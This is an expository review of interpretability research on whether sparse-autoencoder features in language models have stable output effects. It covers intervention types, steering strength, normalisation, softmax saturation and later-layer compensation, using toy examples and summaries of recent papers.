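# Does a feature have one stable effect on a model's output? How strength, context and the kind of intervention change it

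## Features, interventions and what an output label claims

Interpretability research tries to explain a language model's behavior by examining what happens inside it. The explanations are usually in terms of features, which are directions in the model's internal activations that researchers treat as units of meaning. One feature might correspond to Arabic script, another to a particular bridge, and another to bugs in computer code. A feature can have two kinds of label. An input label describes the text that activates the feature. An output label describes how the model's predictions or writing change when someone intervenes on the feature, for instance by turning it up. Researchers who give a feature an output label assume that it has one effect to describe, and experiments can test that assumption.

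### Tokens, the residual stream and features

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vector at each position and adds the result back in. This running vector is called the residual stream. Attention, one component of each layer, moves information between positions, so the vector at the last token can depend on the whole prompt. After the final layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter.

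The individual numbers in a residual-stream vector seldom mean much one at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, far simpler network that rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. If h is the residual-stream vector at one token, then

h ≈ b + Σ a_j d_j

Here b is a constant offset, d_j is the decoder direction of feature j, and a_j is the feature's activation, which is how much of d_j the sum contains at this token. The SAE's encoder computes the activations from h, and nearly all of them are zero. The directions are the same for every input.

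Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, fitted SAEs with up to 34 million features to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and their sum accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. The remainder is reconstruction error, and anyone who edits a feature has to decide how to handle that error.

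An SAE's dictionary is trained to make the sum close to h while keeping the activations few and small. The training objective doesn't include the model's output. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, saw this as an advantage, because a feature's effect on the output could then serve as an independent check that the feature was real. It also means that the training doesn't guarantee anything about a feature's effect on the output.

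### Four ways to intervene

Take a single feature with direction d and current activation a. The four common interventions all add some multiple of d to h, and they differ in how the experimenter picks the multiple. Suppose the feature has activation 4 at one token and 0 at another:

| Intervention | New vector | Amount of d where a was 4 | Amount of d where a was 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding, with α = 10 | h + αd | 14 | 10 |
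| Clamping, with v = 10 | h + (v − a)d | 10 | 10 |
| Scaling, with k = 2.5 | h + (k − 1)a d | 10 | 0 |
| Ablating | h − a d | 0 | 0 |

Adding is the plainest. The experimenter chooses a steering strength, α, and adds αd whatever the feature was doing before.

Clamping holds the feature at a chosen value v. Templeton and colleagues split h into the SAE's sum and the leftover error, replaced a with v in the sum, and added the error back. Only this feature's term changes, so the result is h + (v − a)d. An SAE's encoder never outputs a negative activation, but v can be negative, in which case the edit moves h in the direction opposite to d.

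Scaling multiplies the current activation by k. Ablation removes the feature's contribution. It is the same as scaling by zero or clamping to zero.

Scaling and ablation do nothing at a token where the feature is inactive (see the last column of the table), because any multiple of zero is zero. Adding and clamping can inject the feature's direction at any token, including in prompts unrelated to the feature. So researchers who amplify a feature by clamping often study it on quite different text from researchers who ablate it.

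"Ablation" can mean two different edits. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, distinguish zero-ablation, with the edit −a d, from mean-ablation, which replaces the activation with a fixed reference value r and so has the edit (r − a)d. Mean-ablation is arithmetically the same as clamping the feature at r, so it adds a little of the feature where the feature was inactive.

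Strengths need the same care because their units vary between papers. Templeton and colleagues measure strength in multiples of the feature's highest activation over the SAE's training data. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, instead add the feature's direction, scaled by the largest activation on the current prompt. A strength of 10 therefore means different things in the two papers, and in the second its meaning can also change with the prompt.

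### The output effect

An output effect is the difference between two runs of the model on the same prompt, one with the edit and one without:

effect = F(h + Δ) − F(h)

Δ is the edit, for instance αd or −a d. F is everything the model computes from the edit up to whatever the experimenter measures, such as the logits, the log-probability of one answer, or the generated text.

In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". When they zero-ablated one SAE feature at every position but the first, the probability rose to 0.403. Ablating another feature, which their statistical method had ranked as the most strongly associated with the task, barely changed the probability, although the edit was four times as large. The size of the change to h is evidently a poor guide to the size of its effect on the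 output.

The experiment established the effect of the first of these features only on this prompt, at these token positions, under zero-ablation, and at the strength set by the feature's own activations. Saying that the feature "suppresses the word Turkish" claims more than that. Changing the feature, prompt, positions, intervention or strength gives a separate output effect, which has to be measured separately. The definition gives no reason to expect the two effects to agree, so finding that they do would be a discovery about the model.

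The run without the edit can use either h or the SAE's sum. The sum only approximates h, so using it in place of h changes the run before any feature is edited. Templeton and colleagues add the error, the difference between h and the sum, back in the edited run. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, leave it out of both runs and compare the logits from the SAE's sum with the logits from the same sum minus one feature. Both methods isolate the feature, but they may give different numbers because the later layers start from somewhat different vectors.

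The effect of an edit is also hard to judge from generated text. Each word the model generates becomes part of its input, so changing one early word can alter everything after it, and experimenters usually apply the edit at every position as the text grows. A paragraph about bridges is therefore the accumulated result of many small effects.

### Input labels and output labels

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature whose input and output labels are very different. Its input label is competition in business and finance, because it is active mainly on sentences about that topic. Its output label is war, because amplifying the feature makes the model's output lean towards that concept. The two labels make sense together, since the feature seems to promote "war" in settings where people speak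 of trade wars and bidding wars. But someone who had only the input label would be unlikely to guess the output label.

Researchers also produce the two kinds of label differently. For an input label, they run the model over a large body of text without intervening on it, collect the passages where the feature is most active, and ask a language model to summarise them. For an output label, one method that Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose is to clamp the feature to a high value on 32 random prompts, average the change in each token's logit over all prompts and positions, and summarise the tokens whose logits changed most. Because this method averages the changes, a coherent list of tokens can come from a feature that has much the same effect everywhere or from one whose effects vary a good deal around the mean.

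Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input and output labels of 100 SAE features by hand and judged them similar in 41% of cases. In another 23%, the output label was a broader version of the input label, and in a further 23% the two described different but complementary aspects, as with the war feature. They found no clear relation in the remaining 13%. They compared only input and output labels that had each already passed a test, so agreement may well be lower among features in general.

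A feature with a good input label can also have no visible effect on the model's output. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small models on artificial grammars, where the experimenter knows which concepts generated the text. In a model of simplified English, they found a feature that was active only on adjectives. They clamped it at ten values, ranging from minus to plus its largest observed magnitude, and let the model write. The shares of adjectives and grammatical sentences in the output hardly changed. The result is clear, though these were two-block models, far simpler than a commercial system.

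Some recent work therefore treats the link between the two sides as a claim that needs to be established separately. *From Input to Output* (2026) assigns each feature three hypotheses: one about what activates it, one about how an intervention biases the output, and one about how the first leads to the second. Its example is a feature that responds to cats and, when amplified, makes the model's writing affectionate.

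### The simple picture

Most output labels are based on a simple picture of how a feature works. The decoder direction d and the unembedding matrix U are fixed. If the layers in between passed d along unchanged, and the final normalisation only multiplied everything by a constant, which can be folded into U, then adding αd to the residual stream would change the logits by αUd on any prompt. Clamping would change them by (v − a)Ud, scaling by (k − 1)aUd and ablation by −aUd. All four interventions would move the same tokens in the same proportions, differing only in size and sign. A single list of promoted and suppressed tokens would be a complete output label, and a researcher could compute it from the weights without running the model.

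The logit lens, a common technique, applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding directly to d and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Arad and colleagues treat the top 20 as a faithful explanation of the feature's role.

There is evidence that such lists carry information. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, picked out features whose top tokens formed a coherent cluster, and ablated 100 of them per layer in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. This moved the logit of the feature's top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for features of matched size without a coherent cluster. The result supports the idea that d points at particular tokens. But Liu and Deng tested each feature only by ablation, and only on the prompt that activated it most, so their result doesn't show whether the effect is the same on other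 prompts or at other strengths.

Much of this picture's appeal comes from two demonstrations at Anthropic. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues described a feature for Arabic script in a one-layer model. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. The tokens that its output weights promoted most were mostly pieces of Arabic characters, and ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. They then prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10, which included no Arabic, and held the feature at its highest observed value. The sampled continuations contained Arabic script. The feature's activations, its output weights, ablation and amplification therefore all supported the same label.

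A one-layer model is close to the ideal case, though. Bricken and colleagues' SAE read the activations of the model's only MLP, the component that processes each position separately, and the path from there to the logits is linear apart from a normalisation step. For larger models, they gave heuristic reasons to expect something similar but conceded that they had no conclusive argument.

Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024. When they clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Clamping a feature for code errors to a high value made the model invent an error message for correct code, and clamping it to a negative value made the model give the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. Anthropic then made a version with a strengthened bridge feature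 available online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, if a user asked how to spend $10, this version would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

These demonstrations were striking partly because the edits worked on prompts where the feature was inactive, so a label based on the inputs that activate the feature correctly predicted its effect on the output. However, the researchers in both papers had chosen features that were easy to interpret, and in the Claude experiments they typically had to set features to values outside the range reached on ordinary text.

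The simple picture can fail in several ways. As Hoang and colleagues point out, the decoder direction fixes the immediate change to h but not how that change travels through the later layers, which also respond to everything else in the prompt. The effect also need not grow in proportion to the strength of the intervention. A large enough edit drives the model off-distribution, into internal states that ordinary inputs do not produce, where, as *ScopeSAE* (2026) warns, general degradation of the output obscures the intended effect. Ablating a feature need not have the opposite effect of amplifying it, since the two interventions often act on different prompts and at very different strengths. When an experimenter removes a feature, other parts of the model may compensate, making a feature that matters appear to do nothing.

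## How a fixed direction produces a changing effect

Adding αd to the residual stream changes it by the same vector on every prompt, so any variation in the effect on the output must come from the computation between the edited layer and the predictions. That computation is nonlinear, so doubling the added vector doesn't generally double its effect, and the effect also depends on what else is in the stream.

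### From the edit to the logits

In every layer after the edit, the attention block and then the MLP read a normalised copy of the residual stream and add their results to it. Neither block overwrites anything, so αd is still part of the sum after the last layer. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the steered logits in a form equivalent to

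logits(α) = U · Norm(h + αd + R(α))

Here h is the vector at the edited layer, Norm is the final normalisation, U is the unembedding, and R(α) is the total that the later layers add. R depends on α because those layers take the edited stream as input. The edit therefore affects the logits through a direct path, the term αd, and an indirect path, the change in R. The simple picture includes only the direct path and treats Norm as multiplication by a constant.

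How much the indirect path matters depends partly on where the edit happens. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve a model's answers to maths problems, training one vector at one layer in each run. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector added after the last layer has no later layers to pass through. It mainly made "To" more likely as the first word of the answer, and appending "To" to the prompt gave about three quarters of the same accuracy gain. A vector added one layer earlier could also act through the last layer. It kept over half of its gain when the researchers inserted it after the last layer's attention block, but did only about as well as the last-layer vector when they made it skip the MLP too. Much of the extra benefit therefore came from the MLP's response to the vector.

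An edit made in an earlier layer passes through more layers before the output, and the direction of its effect comes to vary from token to token. Sinii and colleagues measured this variation in the residual stream using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. One layer after the edit, the change at a typical token had a similarity of at least 0.8 with the average change. The similarity then fell over the following layers, though it stayed above 0.3 and rose again near the output.

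*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that the part of the change along the injected direction shrank exponentially from layer to layer. The injected vector αd stays in the sum, so later layers must have added vectors that pointed the other way.

### The first-order approximation

For a small enough edit, one matrix captures both paths. Let J(h) be the matrix of local sensitivities, known as the Jacobian. Each entry gives the rate at which one logit changes when one coordinate of h changes slightly. Then

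logit change ≈ α J(h) d

If the experimenter edits several positions, h stands for the vectors at all of them. The full matrix J(h) is very large, but the experimenter doesn't need to compute it. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) computes the product J(h)d directly by automatic differentiation, which is also used to compute gradients during training.

Context dependence enters because J depends on h, and h depends on the prompt. The gated MLPs in many current models show how. A neuron in such an MLP outputs the product φ(g)·u, where g and u are two weighted sums of the neuron's inputs and φ is a fixed curve that is close to zero when g is very negative. If an edit changes g by δg and u by δu, the output changes by approximately

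φ′(g)·u·δg + φ(g)·δu

This is the one-neuron case of a formula in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026). Apart from the normalisation, δg and δu depend only on d, but g and u depend on the prompt. When g is very negative, both φ(g) and its slope φ′(g) are near zero, so the edit has almost no effect on this neuron's output. When the prompt makes g large, the same edit does change the output.

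The approximation drops the terms that make a direction's effect per unit of strength vary with α. Its formula is a straight line in α, while the true effect is usually a curve tangent to that line at α = 0. According to *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, the dropped terms grow with the square of the edit's size, so doubling a small edit doubles the estimate and roughly quadruples its error.

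Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, explains that a feature's effect is stable only if J(h)d keeps the same direction across prompts, though J(h) itself can vary. If only the length of J(h)d varies, the feature promotes the same tokens in the same proportions, more strongly on some prompts than on others, so one list of tokens still describes its effect. Duan uses this to motivate experiments, since the approximation alone doesn't show how often real features meet the requirement.

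### Normalisation

A model with two coordinates and two tokens is enough to show how normalisation changes an effect. Let h = (0, 2) and d = (1, 0). Token A's logit is the first coordinate after normalisation, and token B's is the second. RMS normalisation, the kind in many recent models, divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. With two coordinates, this always gives a vector of length √2. After the edit the vector is (α, 2), so the gap between A's logit and B's is

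gap = √2 (α − 2) / √(α² + 4)

| α | Vector before normalisation | Actual gap | Gap by the first-order approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 2) | −1.41 | −1.41 |
| 2 | (2, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (4, 2) | 0.63 | 1.41 |
| 20 | (20, 2) | 1.27 | 12.73 |

The gap never reaches 1.41, however large α becomes, because normalisation discards a vector's length and keeps its direction. Once the vector points mostly along d, adding more of d hardly turns it, so the slope of the gap falls from 0.71 per unit of α at the start to 0.008 at α = 20. The approximation is exact at α = 2 by coincidence, but by α = 20 it is wrong by a factor of ten. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) describes the general case, in which the normalised output's sensitivity vanishes for any change that lies along the residual stream itself.

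Now let h = (0, 8). Normalisation turns this into the same vector as before, so the gap again starts at −1.41 and the model makes the same prediction. But α = 2 now moves the gap by only 0.39, compared with 1.41 when h was (0, 2). The same edit can therefore have very different effects on two prompts that produce the same output, because the residual stream vector is longer on one of them.

The edit also affects token B. At α = 2, B's logit has fallen from 1.41 to 1, although d is zero in B's coordinate. Baroni and colleagues studied an extreme version of this in GPT-2 Medium. Certain neurons in its last MLP have large output weights but shift all logits by nearly the same amount, and a uniform shift doesn't change the softmax output. These "confidence neurons" work through the normalisation. They change the length of the residual stream, which shrinks or widens all the gaps between logits.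 Baroni and colleagues replaced every normalisation in the model with a fixed linear scaling and fine-tuned the model to compensate. Replacing the three main confidence neurons with their average values had raised the original model's prediction error but had no effect in the modified model. A list of top tokens computed from the unembedding would not show what such a neuron does.

Researchers often estimate a component's direct effect by reusing the normalisation divisor from the unedited run, which treats the divisor as a constant. Baroni and colleagues compared this shortcut with exact removal for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small. The shortcut's average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect, and it was zero in the model without normalisation. A single SAE feature is usually a smaller part of the residual stream than a whole attention head, so the error for a feature may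 well be lower.

A transformer normalises before every attention block, every MLP and the unembedding, so this kind of saturation can occur at each step along the indirect path.

### From logits to probabilities

The softmax adds another saturation. With two tokens, the probability of A is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)). An edit that raises the gap by exactly 1 takes A from 0.50 to 0.73 on one prompt, from 0.95 to 0.98 on another, and from 0.01 to 0.03 on a third. With more tokens, the first-order change in a token's probability is

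Δp ≈ p × (the token's own logit change − the probability-weighted average logit change)

Even a feature that changes the logits identically on every prompt changes the probabilities by different amounts. For example, Sinii and colleagues added their last-layer vector at every position of the answer, but it raised the probability of "To" mainly at the first generated token, presumably because "To" is seldom as likely at later positions without the vector. Researchers who want to know whether a feature has a fixed effect should therefore compare logits first.

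In the two-token model, the combined saturations prevent the probability of A from exceeding 0.80. It rises from 0.20 with no edit to 0.50 at α = 2 and 0.78 at α = 20. Real models have thousands of coordinates and a much longer normalised vector, so their ceilings can be close to 1.

Attention blocks also contain a softmax, which decides how much weight each earlier position gets. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that if only one position's match score changes, that position's weight follows an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends. On a flat stretch the local sensitivity is almost zero, so the first-order approximation predicts that an edit will have almost no effect. A larger edit may move the weight onto the steep part of the curve. The approximation then underestimates the effect, whereas it overestimated the effect of strong edits in the normalisation example.

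### A later neuron that pushes back

In the normalisation example, turning the feature up always favours A, though by less and less. A single neuron in a later layer can reverse the effect. Suppose a feature with value a adds a to a token's logit by the direct path. A later neuron also receives a, together with a quantity c that the rest of the prompt determines. The neuron is active only when a + c exceeds 3, and it then subtracts twice the excess from the same logit. The feature's total effect is

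E(a) = a − 2·max(0, a + c − 3)

| Feature value a | E when c = 0 | E when c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 |
| 6 | 0 | −4 |
| 8 | −2 | −6 |

In the column for c = 0, if the feature's natural value is 2, ablating it lowers the logit by 2, and so does amplifying it to 6. Two researchers could therefore measure correctly and still disagree, because one who only ablated the feature would say that it promotes the token, while one who only clamped it to 6 would say that it suppresses the token.

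The effect of even a tiny edit depends on the prompt. At a = 2, slightly increasing the feature raises the logit when c = 0 and lowers it when c = 2. The first-order approximation is exact in both cases, but J(h)d has opposite signs, so reducing the strength will not make the effect go in the same direction for both prompts.

MLP neurons with a threshold behave most like this example, and an attention head can too if the edit changes where it attends. There is also good evidence that later layers oppose earlier ones in practice. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, the two additions pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. To test causation, they scaled one layer's contribution up or down before it entered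 the next layer, and found that the next layer opposed larger contributions more. MLPs seemed to do most of the opposing.

The next layer opposed only some directions. Patrawala and colleagues used that layer's Jacobian in Llama-3.1-8B to examine the fifty strongest directions in the previous layer's contribution, which together accounted for at least 15% of its variance. Along many of them, adding one unit caused the next layer to add about −1, cancelling it completely. Along others, the next layer added about 0.5, so one unit became one and a half. The next layer could therefore change two features from the same SAE very differently, although the study tested whole layer contributions and not individual SAE features. The toy neuron responds more strongly than is typical of the opposed directions, because it returns −2 for every unit above its threshold and so reverses the effect instead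 of only cancelling it.

When c = 2 and a = 2, the direct path contributes 2 and the neuron −2, so a feature with two sizeable effects appears to have none. Kramár and colleagues found similar near-cancellation among the components whose importance a first-order estimate had most seriously understated. In one case the direct effect was about 5 times the total effect, and in another about 12 times. When the two paths nearly cancel, a small error in estimating either one can be larger than the total effect.

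### When a fixed effect is a fair summary

A single fixed effect describes a feature well if, over the range of strengths in question, the effect on each prompt is close to linear in strength and shifts the logits in the same direction on every prompt. The normalisation example nearly meets both conditions for small α, since the edit always favours A and only the rate differs between prompts. The neuron example meets them only while a + c stays on one side of 3.

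Researchers can estimate whether the linear approximation fits on a given prompt. For a single output score M, such as the log-probability of one answer, the next term after the linear one is ½α² dᵀHd, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, divide the size of this term by the size of the linear estimate. The ratio grows in proportion to α, so an approximation that is adequate at one strength can be useless at ten times that strength. If the ratio is near 1, the true effect may have the opposite sign from the linear estimate.

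Zhang and Wang compared linear estimates with the effects of real interventions, mostly on attention heads, in models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five most important components, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects, depending on the model and task. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) had earlier found only a weak match between estimated and real effects (R² = 0.27), with estimates about twice the real effects. Both papers swapped in activations from a different prompt, which can change the activations a lot, so their errors don't apply directly to gentle steering. Ablating a strongly active feature can also change the activations a lot.

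Most of the error in Zhang and Wang's experiments came from the rest of the network. The curvature at the component itself had almost no correlation with the curvature of the whole path (r = 0.04), so examining a feature in isolation is unlikely to show how far its effect stays linear. Normalisation is not the only cause, since first-order estimates for GPT-2 Small became no more accurate when Baroni and colleagues removed it.

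A local check also can't detect a bend further along the path. In the neuron example with c = 0 and a = 2, the second-order term is exactly zero, yet the linear estimate for a = 6 is 6 and the true value is 0. Zhang and Wang handle large edits by splitting them into steps and recomputing the slope and curvature at each one. Very small edits can also mislead. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) measures how far a perturbation must turn the residual stream before the later layers respond appreciably. Within this plateau, where the later layers barely respond, the local slope is a poor guide to what a stronger edit would do.

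The best evidence that J(h) describes the effect of an edit comes from small edits on a fixed prompt. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (Nettasinghe and Joseph, 2026) uses a 32-dimensional linear model to predict how strongly an edit at each layer of GPT-2 would shift a final score for a concept such as toxicity. The rank correlation between predicted and measured sensitivity was about 0.77 for the smallest GPT-2, 0.81 for the medium one and 0.995 for the large one. However, Nettasinghe and Joseph measured sensitivity by adding a small vector, subtracting it and comparing the two results, which cancels the second-order term. They also estimated the model's matrices separately for each prompt. Their result therefore supports using J(h) to describe small edits within a prompt, but doesn't show whether J(h)d stays the same from one prompt to the next.

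The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced, replaces J(h) with its average over many texts, as described in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026). The averaged matrix doesn't depend on the prompt, so it gives each direction a single first-order effect. Unlike the logit lens, it takes the later layers into account. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) warns that the average keeps only a direction's general effect and mixes positions where the model is doing very different things. In the neuron example, at a = 2, the slope is +1 on prompts with c = 0 and −1 on prompts with c = 2. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, the average is zero, and the feature appears to do nothing although its effect is equally strong on every prompt.

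## How the effect changes as steering strength rises

When a researcher turns a feature up, its effect on the output can grow, saturate or change in kind. If it grows, doubling the strength moves the same tokens about twice as far. If it saturates, extra strength adds little, as in the normalisation example. The effect changed in kind in the neuron example, where turning the feature up far enough reversed it. A single output label can describe a feature whose effect grows or saturates, perhaps with a note about strength, but it will be wrong at some strengths if the effect changes in kind.

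The cleanest test is to compare the logit changes at two strengths. If they keep the same proportions across tokens, the kind of effect hasn't changed. Experimenters more often measure probabilities, generated text or benchmark scores, all of which can suggest that the kind of effect has changed when it hasn't.

### Weak steering and activation plateaus

Very small edits often do almost nothing, because ordinary activations sit on plateaus where the later layers barely respond. These plateaus may come from error correction. Many researchers think that language models represent more features than they have dimensions (superposition). The feature directions then can't all be perpendicular, so each active feature also makes others appear slightly active. A network that computes with such features has to remove this noise without removing the real features. If it does, small edits should have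 more effect along a feature's direction than along a direction that mixes several features.

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* tested this prediction in June 2026. The main experiments took the residual stream at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B, at the last token of 30 short snippets of web text. They rotated this vector towards a chosen direction, keeping its length constant, and measured how far the residual stream moved near the end of the model. The plateau "broke" at the angle where the median response crossed a threshold. The experiments then repeated the measurement with mixtures of two directions and fitted the results to

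(x₁/s₁)^p + (x₂/s₂)^p = 1

Here x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of the two directions in a mixture that just breaks the plateau, and s₁ and s₂ are the amounts needed to break it with each direction alone. If p = 2, the pure directions are no more effective than their mixtures. If p is larger, a mixture has to be bigger to have the same effect.

| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
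| Contrastive (average difference between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home") | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| SAE decoder directions | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| Directions optimised to have a large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Average difference between unrelated prompts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Main axes of variation in the activations | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

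The result for contrastive directions also held in five other models, and when steering added a vector to the activation instead of rotating it. The SAE result comes from only the 33 most active features in one model, Gemma-2-9B.

The preference for feature directions is consistent but small. At p = 2.28, an evenly balanced mixture has to be only about 4% larger than at p = 2. The true preference may be stronger, because SAE directions probably match the model's own features imperfectly. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions, but between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. Plateaus may also reflect some general robustness rather than error correction, and a high p doesn't prove that a direction is a feature.

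For output labels, the differences between directions probably matter more. When the experiments measured response as the change in the model's output probabilities, the most responsive direction was up to 70 times as responsive as the least. The same α can therefore leave one feature on its plateau and push another well past it, and a feature that does nothing at a low strength may have a large effect at a higher one.

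A curve can also start flat without any plateau, because raising the logit of a very unlikely token adds little to its probability. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that a concept can become much more likely and still be too rare to appear in generated text. A curve based on generated text would then show a threshold even if the logits had been rising steadily from the start.

### Why probabilities rise and then fall

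Taimeskhanov and colleagues also offer a theory of moderate steering strengths. They study a simplified model with no later layers and no normalisation. Each context has its own vector h, which training can set freely, and the logits are Wh for a fixed matrix W. The vocabulary divides into separate concepts, each context contains tokens from only one concept, and a token is more likely after a context from its own concept than after a context from another concept. They also assume the model has learned the frequencies in its training data perfectly.

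Their steering vector is a difference of means. It is the average vector for contexts that belong to the target concept, minus the average for an equal number of contexts that don't. Adding α times this vector changes the logit of each token z by αM(z), apart from a constant shared by all tokens. M(z) is the token's average log-probability after the target contexts minus its average log-probability after the others. The steered probability is therefore

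p_α(z) = p(z) e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(y) e^(αM(y))

where the sum runs over all tokens y. The simple picture is exactly true in this model, with M as the single list of effects on every prompt.

Even so, the probabilities of most tokens rise and then fall as α increases. The softmax formula in the previous section implies that a token gains probability only while its M is above the probability-weighted average. Steering raises this average by shifting probability towards tokens with a high M, and a token's probability starts to fall once the average exceeds its M. The only exceptions are the tokens with the highest M, whose probabilities always rise with α, and those with the lowest M, whose probabilities always fall.

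A made-up example with two concepts shows the pattern. After a sentence about the weather, suppose the model gives "ecstatic" a probability of 0.01, "happy" 0.09, "rain" 0.60 and "fog" 0.30. After a joyful sentence, the four probabilities are 0.30, 0.60, 0.09 and 0.01. Steering the weather sentence towards joy gives:

| α | ecstatic | happy | rain | fog | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
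| 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.31 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | over 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.09 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | over 0.99 |

At α = 1, the model predicts exactly what it would after a joyful sentence. The probability of "happy" peaks just before that point and is back at 0.09 by α = 3. Steering changes the logits in the same proportions at every strength, and "happy" becomes less likely only because the logit for "ecstatic" rises faster. A researcher who tracked only "happy" might wrongly conclude that the direction promotes the word at moderate strength and does nothing at high strength.

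The steering strength at which a token's probability peaks depends on the prompt. After the joyful sentence, "happy" is already just past its peak, so steering with α = 0.5 lowers its probability from 0.60 to 0.48. After the weather sentence, the same steering raises it from 0.09 to 0.40. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that, on any given prompt, tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens inside it.

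The probability of the whole target concept always rises with α, following a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve), as in the last column of the table. How the probability of any other concept changes depends on that concept's values of M. If they are all lower than those of the remaining tokens, the concept's probability falls steadily as α rises. If they include neither the highest nor the lowest values, its probability approaches zero as α becomes very large, whether positive or negative. This limit follows from the paper's formula, although a sentence below the formula wrongly describes a return to the unsteered value.

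The theory also predicts how much steering harms the model's predictions in general. The measure is cross-entropy, the average surprise of the model at the actual next token, so lower is better. For small α,

increase in cross-entropy ≈ ½ V α²

where V is the variance of M under the model's unsteered predictions, averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum, where the curve is flat. The target concept's probability, however, does start to rise in proportion to α. In the example, if both kinds of sentence are equally common, α = 0.1 raises the joy words from 0.10 to 0.15 after the weather sentence and increases cross-entropy by about 0.011. Doubling α raises them to 0.21 but makes the cost about four times as large. So the theory gives a reason to expect a range of strengths where steering has a visible effect at a modest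 cost.

### How well the theory fits real models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer model with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They steered towards twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. In the main experiments, they built each steering vector from 500 generated texts that expressed the concept and 500 that the model wrote from an empty prompt.

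The researchers plotted the probabilities of the eight tokens that were most likely at α = 200. Most of these probabilities rose and then fell, and a few kept rising, as the theory predicts. Many of the tokens were related to the concept, such as "murderous" and "terror" for evil. Plotting only these eight tokens keeps the plots readable but doesn't show how common the pattern is across the whole vocabulary.

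To measure the probability of a whole concept, the researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength and asked a language model whether each one contained the concept. Most of the curves of probability against strength were sigmoidal. Concepts such as lying gave messier curves than joy, and results from steering in early layers fitted the theory worst. For some concepts and layers, a punctuation mark became the most likely token over a range of strengths, and the text degenerated.

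The prediction about cross-entropy was the most accurate. Cross-entropy, measured on a million tokens of web text, formed a U shape around a steering strength of α = 0 in every model. It grew quadratically only near zero and levelled off at large strengths, where the output stops depending on the prompt.

The theory was less successful at predicting which tokens would dominate at high strength. When the researchers steered at the last layer, these tended to be the tokens with the most extreme M, but at middle layers they generally weren't. This would be expected if the later layers, which the theory leaves out, change which tokens the vector promotes. The rise-and-fall pattern still appears because any steady shift in the logits will produce it, whichever tokens become most likely. The pattern is therefore weak evidence that a real feature has one fixed list of effects.

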